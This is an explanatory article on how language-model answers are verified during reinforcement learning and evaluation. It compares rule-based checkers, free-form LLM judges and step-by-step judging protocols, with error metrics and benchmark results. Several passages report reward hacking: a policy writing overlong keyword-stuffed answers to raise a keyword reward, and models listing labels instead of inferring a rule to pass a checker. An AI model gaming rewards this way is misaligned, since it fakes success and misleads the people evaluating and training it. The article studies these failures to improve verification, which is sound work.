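# Checking open-ended answers with rules, free-form LLM judges and step-by-step protocols

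## What a verifier does and why open-ended answers are hard to check

A verifier determines whether a language model's response counts as correct during training or testing. It can be a short program, another language model, or both together. The model being trained or tested writes a response to a question, called the prompt. Each prompt comes with a reference answer that the dataset's makers consider correct. The verifier compares the response with the reference answer and returns a score, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

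The score then has one of two uses. In an evaluation, researchers average it over many prompts and report the average as the model's accuracy. In training, an algorithm treats it as a reward and adjusts the model, called the policy, to make high-scoring responses more likely. A wrong verdict in an evaluation slightly changes the reported accuracy. In training, the damage can build up because the algorithm reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers, as Gupta and Joshi point out in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

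### Kinds of answer

Some questions have a single value as their answer, such as a number, an algebraic expression or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The same value can often be written in more than one way, but the likely forms are few enough that a programmer can list most of them. Gupta and Joshi give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal, though a program that compares strings may treat them as different.

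Free-form answers are phrases, sentences or paragraphs, and a correct one may share almost no words with the reference answer. Such answers are common. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the reference answers to real mathematics examination questions were single-word values or expressions. Across a wider range of subjects the share was 45.4%. The average reference answer in their mathematics test sets was 33.7 words long at elementary level and 53.9 at high-school level, compared with 1 word in GSM8K and 1.3 in MATH, two collections of mathematics problems that researchers often train models on. The examination questions were machine-translated from Chinese, so the exact shares are specific to that collection, but they suggest that a verifier built for GSM8K would have no rule for many of the answers it had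 to check.

Other tasks have no single reference answer, for instance a request to analyse how a chemical modification changes a molecule's properties. There a rubric takes its place: a list of criteria, often weighted, and a judge who decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the usual formula. Criterion $r_i$ carries $p_i$ points, and $M(x, y, r_i)$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

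$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i \, M(x, y, r_i)}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i}$$

Points may be negative, so that a criterion can penalise a fault, and the sum in the denominator leaves those out.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a science benchmark from OpenAI, includes both olympiad questions and research tasks. The olympiad questions end in a number, an expression or a short phrase. Each research task has a 10-point rubric, and a response needs seven points to pass. The benchmark includes both because questions that are easy to verify tend to leave less room for open-ended work.

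Some tests mix these approaches. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a test of how well models understand long videos, pairs a prose reference answer of 60 to 140 words with a list of that answer's claims. A judge model marks each claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted by the response. The judge does not grade anything else the response adds, so a false addition lowers the score only if it contradicts a claim on the list.

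A reference answer makes the judge's work much easier, even when the answer is long. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had language models grade answers to 24 open-ended examination questions, then took the rubric apart. Without the criteria but with the official answer, nothing measurable changed. When Lin removed the official answer too, the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability on which 1 means perfect agreement between grades, fell from 0.888 to 0.628. Twenty-four questions is a small base, but the finding fits one by Su and colleagues. They gave two different judge models the expert-written reference along with each response, and the two agreed closely on which responses were right: Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, exceeded 0.86. (Two judges can agree and both be wrong, of course.)

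### Two invented examples

Two made-up questions illustrate the difficulty. Question A asks how many passengers used an airport in 2019, and the reference answer is "9.5 million". Question B asks why a bridge closed, and the reference answer is "The bridge closed because spring floodwater washed away the soil under its north pier." Training prompts often ask the model to put its final answer in a box, written `\boxed{...}` in LaTeX, so that a program can find it. Some of the made-up responses to question A follow this convention.

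| Label | Invented response | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | `\boxed{9.5 million}` | Yes |
| A2 | `\boxed{9,500,000}` | Yes |
| A3 | Roughly nine and a half million passengers used it. | Yes |
| A4 | `\boxed{9.5 billion}` | No |
| A5 | In 2018 the airport handled `\boxed{9.5 million}` passengers. | No |
| B1 | The crossing had to shut after high water in spring scoured out the ground beneath the northern support. | Yes |
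| B2 | The bridge closed because spring floodwater cracked its deck. | No |

A4 differs from the reference by only one letter but is wrong by a factor of a thousand. A3 is correct even though it has no digits and no box. In A5 the boxed figure is correct, but the sentence as a whole answers a question about a different year. Whether A5 should fail depends partly on what the score is for. The table counts it as wrong because of the year, but someone who cares only about the figure might accept it. Gupta and Joshi describe the same choice for reasoning. If the score should reflect valid reasoning, the verifier should treat a correct final answer reached through flawed steps as an error.

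In question B, a verifier that counted shared words would score B2, the wrong answer, above B1, the correct one. B1 is a faithful paraphrase of the reference but shares only the words "the" and "spring" with it. B2 repeats the first six words of the reference exactly and gets the flood right, but misstates the damage.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

A rule-based checker is a program that extracts an answer from the response, for example by taking the content of the box, and may strip commas, spaces or units. It then compares the result with the reference by fixed rules. These may accept identical strings, numbers within a tolerance, or algebraic expressions that a mathematics library can show to be equal. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented language models, describes one of the simplest versions, used for GSM8K, which takes the last number in the response and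 compares it with the label. A rule-based checker always returns the same verdict for the same input, but it recognises only the forms of an answer that its rules cover.

In free-form judging, a language model compares the response with the reference. The judge model receives both, usually with the question, and is asked, for example, to reply true or false to whether the two answers mean the same thing. "Free-form" means that the prompt specifies what the judge must decide but not how to decide it. The judge can use what it has learned about paraphrase, units and number words. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the judge's verdict on the same response may differ between runs. A judge can also give a graded score. Su and colleagues, for instance, told their judge to output only 0 or 1 and used the probability it assigned to that output as a reward between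 0 and 1.

Structured verbal verification (SVV) also uses a language model as judge, but gives it a written procedure to follow. The judge might first have to state the reference answer's type, then copy out the answer found in the response, then apply the comparison prescribed for that type, writing down each result before the next step. The judge uses the same procedure, written in ordinary language, for every question. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed the method for training models that reason about images, and also calls the procedure a Verbal Program (VP). The prescribed steps, the order of the output and the scoring scheme make up a judging protocol. Unlike a computer program's interpreter, a judge model can skip or misapply a step.

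### Counting errors

To test a verifier, researchers need responses that people have already judged correct or wrong. In a made-up example, human experts label 100 responses, 60 as correct and 40 as wrong, and the verifier then judges each one.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| Verifier rejects | 12 | 34 | 46 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

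The 6 wrong answers that the verifier accepts are false positives, and the 12 correct answers that it rejects are false negatives. The usual measures all come from this table:

- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts: 6/40, or 15%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects: 12/60, or 20%.
- Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that it accepts: 48/60, or 80%.
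- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are in fact correct: 48/54, or 89%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 84%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 82/100, or 82%.
- The Youden index, J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate: 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

Precision depends on the mix of answers as well as on the verifier. If the same verifier checks 1,000 responses to harder questions, of which only 100 are correct, then at the same error rates it accepts 80 correct answers and 135 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 37%. F1 ignores correct rejections. A verifier that accepted all 100 responses in the table would have an F1 of 75% but a J of zero, which better reflects its inability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

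None of these figures measures consistency, the share of inputs on which repeated runs all give the same verdict. A consistency figure means little without the number of runs and the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. If a judge gives its usual verdict 95% of the time on every input, independently in each run, two runs agree on about 90% of inputs, but five runs all agree on only 77%. Wang and colleagues tested SVV with five runs at a temperature of 0.7 and counted an input as consistent only if all five verdicts matched. High consistency is no evidence of accuracy, since a program that rejects every answer is also perfectly consistent.

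### From verdict to training signal

The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3*. An earlier approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores responses with a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR puts a verification function in its place:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if response } y \text{ to prompt } x \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

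*Tulu 3* set α to 10 and trained on roughly 30,000 prompts, all from tasks that a program could check. Most later work sets α to 1. Many systems also use a score of 0 or 1 even where a graded score is possible, because this gives the policy less room to exploit the verifier, as Cai, Wang and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). A verifier can still give the wrong verdict on a "verifiable" question.

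A reward of 1 carries little information by itself. On an easy question almost every response earns it, and on a hard one it marks a rare success. Training algorithms therefore work with an advantage, the reward minus what one would have expected on that prompt. *Tulu 3* used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group's average reward stands in for the prediction. If response $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, and the rewards in its group have the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

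$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token, or word fragment, in the response receives this same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and took its rewards from a learned reward model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, later popularized using GRPO with verifiable rewards.

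If the verifier accepts two responses in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all accepted or all rejected, based on recorded solve rates for about 215,000 mathematics problems.

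*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. Formulas in Bay and Yearick imply that, other things equal, a question with one success in eight moves the policy about 66% as far as an evenly split question when the algorithm divides, and about 44% as far when it does not. Wang and colleagues trained with groups of eight responses and no division. With or without the division, each response's advantage depends on the group mean, so one wrong verdict changes the advantages of all eight.

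## How rule-based checkers match an answer

A rule-based checker extracts an answer from the response, puts it into a standard form (normalises it) and compares it with the reference. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing checkers with the company's NeMo Gym toolkit, recommends keeping extraction separate from comparison. A programmer can then see whether a score of 0 means the checker found no answer or found one that did not match.

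### From response to score

The program usually takes the answer from the last `\boxed{...}` in the response, because a model may also box intermediate results. A pattern that stops at the first closing brace would extract only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, so NVIDIA's code counts opening and closing braces until they balance. If the prompt specifies a phrase such as "Final answer:" instead, the program takes whatever follows it. For multiple-choice questions, the code also checks that the extracted letter is one of the options, since a loose pattern can pick up a stray letter from ordinary prose. Gupta and Joshi, citing *Tulu 3*, report that differences in extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

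Normalisation then removes differences that should not affect the verdict. The program may convert everything to lower case, delete the commas in large numbers, strip units, or replace the LaTeX command `\dfrac` with `\frac`, which prints the same fraction at a different size. For short text answers, a common method also removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". NVIDIA warns against replacing synonyms automatically, because doing so can make different answers match without anyone noticing. It suggests storing a list of accepted alternatives with each question instead.

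A rule-based checker usually starts with the fastest test, whether the two strings are identical. If that fails, it compares them as numbers and then as formulas. A computer algebra library can show that `x(x + 1)` and `x^2 + x` are equivalent by simplifying their difference to zero. Simplification can hang on awkward expressions, so a checker needs a time limit.

In simplified form, the whole program looks like this:

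```
check(response, reference):
    answer = content of the last \boxed{...}
    if there is no box:
        answer = text after the last "Final answer:"
    if there is still no answer: return 0

    a = normalise(answer)      # lower case; no commas,
    r = normalise(reference)   # outer spaces or final full stop

    if a and r are identical: return 1
    if a and r are both numbers:
        return 1 if |a - r| <= 0.000001 * max(|a|, |r|), else 0
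    if a and r are both formulas:
        return 1 if a - r simplifies to 0, else 0
    return 0
```

The table shows what this program does with the invented responses about the airport (reference "9.5 million") and the bridge.

| Response | What happens | Score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "9.5 million" in a box | Identical to the reference | 1 | 1 |
| A2, "9,500,000" in a box | Becomes "9500000"; the reference contains a word and is not a number, so the numeric test never runs | 0 | 1 |
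| A3, "nine and a half million" in a sentence | No box and no "Final answer:" | 0 | 1 |
| A4, "9.5 billion" in a box | The strings differ | 0 | 0 |
| A5, the right figure for the wrong year | The box matches; extraction has discarded the year | 1 | 0 |
| B1, the correct paraphrase | No box and no "Final answer:" | 0 | 1 |
| B2, the wrong account of the damage | No box and no "Final answer:" | 0 | 0 |

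The program accepts only one of the four correct answers. It fails to extract A3 and B1, and A2 fails the comparison because normalisation has no rule for "million". It rejects B2 only because the box is missing, not because of what B2 says about the bridge. Even with boxes, B1 and B2 would both fail the comparison, since neither is identical to the reference sentence.

The programmer can easily make the checker accept A2 by adding a rule that turns "9.5 million" into 9500000, with a similar rule for "billion" so that A4 still fails. (Wang and colleagues use the same pair, 9.5 million and 9,500,000, as an example of equivalent numbers in the instructions for their judge.) To accept A3, the checker needs rules for number words, for "and a half", for "roughly", and for finding an unmarked answer. To accept B1, it would need a rule that recognises "scoured out the ground" as a paraphrase of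 "washed away the soil", and a different paraphrase would need a separate rule.

Looser rules accept more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The last-number rule from *Tulu 3* extracts 9.5 from both "9.5 million" and "9.5 billion", so it would accept A4 if the label were 9.5.

### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured such errors on real responses in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses to each question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled every response as correct or wrong. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a fifth dataset, of general-science questions, and agreed with GPT-4o almost completely (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

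The three checkers tested are all in common use. The checker in VERL, a training framework, mainly compares strings. The Qwen-Math and Hugging Face checkers also parse LaTeX and can recognise some equivalent formulas. The table gives each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
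|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 on all four mathematics sets and at least 0.98 on general science, so an accepted answer was nearly always correct. This was probably due in part to the model, which got most questions right and so left few wrong answers to accept. Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86%, but that matches the average for the VERL checker alone. The other two checkers average 92% and 93% in mathematics.

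The general-science results are more worrying. They come from WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that covers subjects such as physics and finance. The checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of its correct answers because the answers take many more forms than the rules cover. Even in mathematics, the checkers missed some ordinary equivalences. One checker rejected "45°" where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference used the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose four things out of n.

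Recall also fell as the models answering the questions became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only the stronger models can solve, because the rules tend to mark correct answers to those questions as wrong. If they are right, a checker that works well at first may become less reliable as the policy improves.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejected answers, on a larger scale. They generated four responses to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and ran a widely used rule-based checker called Prime Verifier on them. It rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then reviewed these rejections, and Xu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both accepted it. About 87,000 (38.5%) passed. They checked 200 of those by hand and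 found one mistake.

The abstract misleadingly says that false negatives affect over 38% of responses. The 38.5% is a share of the checker's rejections, whereas a false-negative rate is a share of the correct answers. There were about a million responses in all, four to each of 250,000 problems. If the checker correctly accepted most of the responses other than these rejections, its false-negative rate was closer to 10%, which would fit the mathematics results of Huang and colleagues. It would also fit a result from Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, and accepted no wrong ones.

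Most of the errors Xu and colleagues found came from differences in language, where the response or the reference contained ordinary words. The next most common causes were formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. In one group of problems, CN_K12, more than half of the rejected responses were correct. The makers of the dataset had selected all of these questions as suitable for automatic checking, so the rate of such errors is likely to be higher for open-ended answers.

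### How much depends on the settings

Audits of real responses need someone to decide which answers are correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this by starting from the reference answer and rewriting it in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing `\dfrac` for `\frac`. A checker that rejects the rewritten answer has made a mistake. Xin also changes the answer's value, for instance by adding 1, to test whether the checker accepts wrong answers. The study applied 43 such changes to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and recorded 307,420 verdicts.

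The audit covered four configurations. Two were settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library: the default, which reads LaTeX, and one that reads only plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser derived from the *DeepSeekMath* code. The fourth was a cascade that compares strings, then numbers, then formulas, much like the pseudocode above. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms of answer it is meant to handle. That seems fair to the programmers, but the published rates therefore cover different sets of rewrites. The right-hand column below, calculated from Xin's counts, gives the rates for all four on the same 31,266 rewrites.

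| Configuration | Accepted, of the forms it claims to handle | Accepted, of all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

On the common set the string normaliser no longer leads, because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. Math-Verify's verdicts under the two settings differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret when a paper names the library but not its settings, and Xin notes that papers almost never state the settings.

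Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the default Math-Verify setting's errors. For example, both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one checker accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin argues that the real problem is much easier to fix. The 93.0% is high partly because about half of all the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. Rewrites of sets failed about as often (37.5%, against 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation), but there were far fewer of them.

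Models do not produce the 43 variations equally often, so none of these percentages is an error rate on real responses, as Xin acknowledges. This probably explains why Math-Verify's default setting does worse here than the Hugging Face checker did in Huang and colleagues' mathematics tests.

The cascade, by contrast, accepted every rewrite it could parse, but it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. A training program that scores a crash as 0 would treat those answers as wrong. A programmer needs to distinguish crashes from rejections, because better comparison rules don't help when an answer never reaches them.

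### How rules come to accept wrong answers

The cascade also produced the audit's clearest false positives. It accepts a number that differs from the reference by no more than one part in 10,000, so 501 fails against a reference of 500 (off by 0.2%), but 10,001 passes against 10,000 (off by exactly 0.01%). Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted the other 206, a threshold that the overall false-positive rate of 16.0% does not show.

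The pseudocode has the same flaw for larger numbers. It uses the tolerance from NVIDIA's example, one part in a million, so it accepts off-by-one answers once the reference reaches a million. This hardly matters for the airport, since 9.5 million is a rounded figure, but an off-by-one answer is wrong when a problem asks for the number of ways to seat a dinner party. NVIDIA advises setting the tolerance for each task according to the task's units and the precision it needs.

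Other false positives occur when the program tests for something that usually accompanies a correct answer but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the checker for the bridge question looks for the word "floodwater". B2 passes because it contains the word, even though it gets the damage wrong. A response that said floodwater had nothing to do with the closure would also pass. B1 fails because it doesn't contain the word.

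More elaborate programs can have this weakness too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks models to infer a general rule from examples, but its checker tests only whether the output assigns the right label to each example. Models trained with verifiable rewards learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Even a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each step of a formal proof, confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem.

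Given these cases, the near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues measured may not generalize. They tested short mathematical answers, for which matching the reference is almost the same as being correct. The responses also came from models that were not being trained against the checkers they tested.

### Keyword rewards for long answers

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend rules to answers of a paragraph or more. Their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), uses a language model only before training starts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lists the key points from each reference answer that a response should cover, then picks out keywords or phrases of one or two words from the reference for each point. On average, these make up about 15% of the reference text.

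During training a program searches the response for the keywords and compares their order with the order in the reference. For key point $m$, let $K_z^m$ be the sequence of keywords in the reference and $K_y^m$ the sequence in the response, including any repetitions. With $M$ key points, the content reward is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_z^m), \text{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

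LCS stands for longest common subsequence, the longest list of keywords that appears in both sequences in the same order, though other keywords may come in between. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence discourages padding. If the keywords for the bridge question are "floodwater", "soil" and "north pier", a response that uses each once in that order scores 3/3, while one that goes through the list twice scores 3/6.

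A separate style reward checks features such as length and formatting. GPT-4o-mini writes these checks in advance as short Python functions and gives each a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 open-ended prompts and averaged its scores on five tests of instruction following and general response quality. The average was 31.1 with RLVRR, 28.8 with a learned reward model and 28.3 with GPT-4o-mini as a judge using a checklist. Training the model to imitate the reference answers gave 26.7 with the same 10,000 prompts and 30.5 with 100,000. The rules added only 0.71% to the time per training step compared with assigning random rewards.

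The ordering was essential. When Jiang and colleagues scored responses by the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in them, the average fell to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 with no content reward. The model had learned to write very long answers that included more of the keywords. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving its answers, and it happened even though the rule contained no language model.

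Better average scores don't show that the reward can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. With the three keywords above, B2 scores 1/3 for content because it mentions floodwater. B1, which is correct, scores zero because it uses the words "ground" and "northern support" instead. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting three reference answers to each prompt and, for every key point, using whichever one matches best. B1 would score well if one of the other references used its wording. The extra references helped a little, as the benchmark average dropped from 31.1 to 30.7 with only one. The method seems useful for training a model to cover the right topics in a sensible order, but poor for deciding whether a particular explanation is true.

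### What determinism guarantees

A rule-based checker gives repeatable verdicts only if its software and settings stay the same. Xin had to pin one supporting library to a specific version because the results differed between versions. A time limit can also cause some variation, since a slow symbolic comparison may finish on one machine and time out on another.

Wang and colleagues' comparison used 273 pairs of answers that they chose to be difficult. The rule-based checker was only 67.0% accurate on these pairs. It was also perfectly consistent, so taking a majority vote over five runs would not correct its errors.

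A rule-based checker's errors are unevenly spread across responses. If the program cannot read a certain notation, it rejects every correct answer written that way, and a model that answers the same question several times will often use the same notation each time. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment by Xin in which a checker's failures tended to occur together, with an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same prompt. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt.

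Because rule-based checkers are deterministic, a programmer can reproduce an error, correct the rule, and add the case to a set of tests. NVIDIA recommends including an unusual but valid form of the answer, a near miss that must fail, and a response with more than one final answer. For the airport question, A2 and A4 would make a good pair of tests, because any rule for "million" has to accept one and reject the other.

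## How free-form LLM judges reach a verdict

A free-form judge needs no rule for "million" and no list of paraphrases. A short program puts the question, the reference answer and the response into a template, adds an instruction, and sends the result to a language model. For response A5 from the airport example, the prompt might be:

```
Below are a question, its reference answer and a response to check.
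Is the response equivalent to the reference answer?
Reply with TRUE or FALSE only.
```

Question: How many passengers used the airport in 2019?
Reference answer: 9.5 million
Response: In 2018 the airport handled \boxed{9.5 million} passengers.
```

The judge model processes the whole response, so the verdict doesn't depend on finding a boxed answer. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If TRUE gets 0.8 and FALSE gets 0.2, the judge replies TRUE at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it replies FALSE in about one run in five. The program converts the reply to 1 or 0, and it needs a rule for replies such as "Partly correct". If the program scores them as 0, it counts the judge's failure to follow instructions as a rejection of the answer.

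### Bare prompts, free reasoning and missing references

With a bare prompt like this one, the judge gives its verdict immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Other prompts let it reason however it likes first, so the verdict also depends on that reasoning. For A5, the judge might write that the response is about 2018 and the question about 2019, then reply FALSE. Or it might never mention the year, because the prompt doesn't specify what to check.

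*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) compared several prompts on 100 responses to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judges were Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B, all weak by current standards. Cohen's kappa between their majority verdict and that of three human annotators was 0.79, both with a prompt that requested True or False and a brief explanation and with one that allowed only True or False. It fell to 0.66 with a looser prompt that neither required nor ruled out an explanation. Requesting an explanation may have made no difference because the prompt mentioned it after the verdict, and an explanation given after the verdict can't change it.

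A judge can also reach a verdict from the question and the response alone, without a reference answer. It then has to know the correct answer or work it out. Working it out is possible for a mathematics problem, but not for the passenger count of an airport that the judge knows nothing about.

### What a bare prompt leaves open

The verdicts in the table are guesses at what a capable judge would return for the invented examples with the bare prompt above, not recorded output.

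| Response | Likely verdict | What the judge must decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "9.5 million" in a box | TRUE | Nothing |
| A2, "9,500,000" in a box | TRUE | Nothing |
| A3, "roughly nine and a half million" | TRUE | Whether "roughly" or the missing box matters |
| A4, "9.5 billion" in a box | FALSE | Nothing, if it notices the different letter |
| A5, the right figure for the wrong year | Uncertain | Whether the year is part of the answer |
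| B1, the correct paraphrase | TRUE | Whether "after high water" names the cause |
| B2, the wrong account of the damage | Uncertain | Whether the right cause makes up for the wrong damage |

A capable judge would probably accept all four correct answers, but the rule-based checker accepted only one. The two uncertain cases are wrong answers that are partly right.

Units raise a similar problem. If a response gave only "9.5", one judge might treat the missing "million" as a slip, and another might treat the answer as wrong by a factor of a million. Format matters if the policy was told to box its answer and the score is supposed to reward following that instruction, but the judge can't know this unless the prompt includes it. The bare prompt also has no rule for extra claims. If B1 also gave a false date for the closure, the reference sentence would neither confirm nor contradict it.

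Human annotators and LLM judges sometimes reach different verdicts. In one of Badshah and Sajjad's examples, the question asked for Neil Armstrong's exact words on the Moon. The response had "one small step for man", but the reference had "a man". The human annotators accepted the response, while the judges rejected it. Badshah and Sajjad side with the judges, which seems right because the question asked for exact words. The missing "a" would hardly matter if the question were about what Armstrong meant.

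Equivalence to the reference is sometimes the wrong test. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that requires a simplified expression. A response that equals the reference but isn't simplified should fail, although a judge that compares the two expressions will correctly find them equivalent. The paper also describes references that list several acceptable answers, where a response needs to match only one. If the question had required every solution to an equation, the same response would be incomplete. The judge can tell these cases apart only by reading the question.

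### Accuracy on labelled responses

To measure how often judges are right, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench*. They collected questions from 41 sources, sorted them by type of answer (numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice options and strings of text) and had 22 models answer them. At least two people labelled each response in the final set, which has 250 questions of each type, each with one correct and one wrong response. A verifier that accepted every response would therefore score 50%.

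To build a harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues generated about 1.45 million responses with 18 open models and had five language models judge them. They selected responses on which the judges split three to two, and people labelled a sample of these. The final set has 1,000 responses, 291 correct and 709 wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The table gives each verifier's accuracy in per cent. All except the rule-based Math-Verify are general-purpose models with a judging prompt.

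| Verifier | Numbers | Strings | All of VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 95.2 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |

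Judges have the clearest advantage on strings. Math-Verify does barely better than chance on them, while the better judges are right more than 90% of the time. Strings that require the verifier to compare meanings, as the bridge question does, are harder. GPT-4o scored 85.3% on these, compared with 93.3% on strings with a specific wording.

On the hard set, GPT-4o only just beats a program that rejects everything. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B were among the five judges that Yan and colleagues used to select the responses. At least two of those five had to be wrong about every response, so low scores for them are built in. Math-Verify's 76.0% doesn't show that rules beat GPT-4o on difficult cases either, since a strict checker benefits when most of the answers are wrong. The hard set is useful for ranking judges, but not for estimating how often they err on ordinary responses. (The text of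 the paper gives 72.4% as the best score on it, which contradicts the paper's own results table.)

Written reasoning may help most on difficult cases. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, beats the closely related DeepSeek-V3 by 0.4 points on VerifyBench but by 6.9 on the hard set. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

*CompassVerifier* introduced VerifierBench, another benchmark that concentrates on disputed cases. Liu and colleagues started with over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models. They had three sizes of Qwen2.5 judge the responses without reasoning, and discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest with reasoning, using several different prompts. Human annotators labelled the responses on which its verdicts still differed, and these make up most of the test set.

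VerifierBench has a third label, "invalid", for faulty questions and for responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. About 7% of the test set has this label. A judge limited to TRUE and FALSE would have to mark a truncated response as wrong, as if the model had finished and failed to solve the problem.

Both benchmarks leave out proofs and open-ended questions, so they provide little evidence about long explanations. VerifierBench also leaves out numerical answers with no clear margin of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 rubric benchmark of 18 judges. On the harder half of its disputed items, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. The equivalent Youden indices are 0.11 and 0.70, so the weakest judge did little better than guessing.

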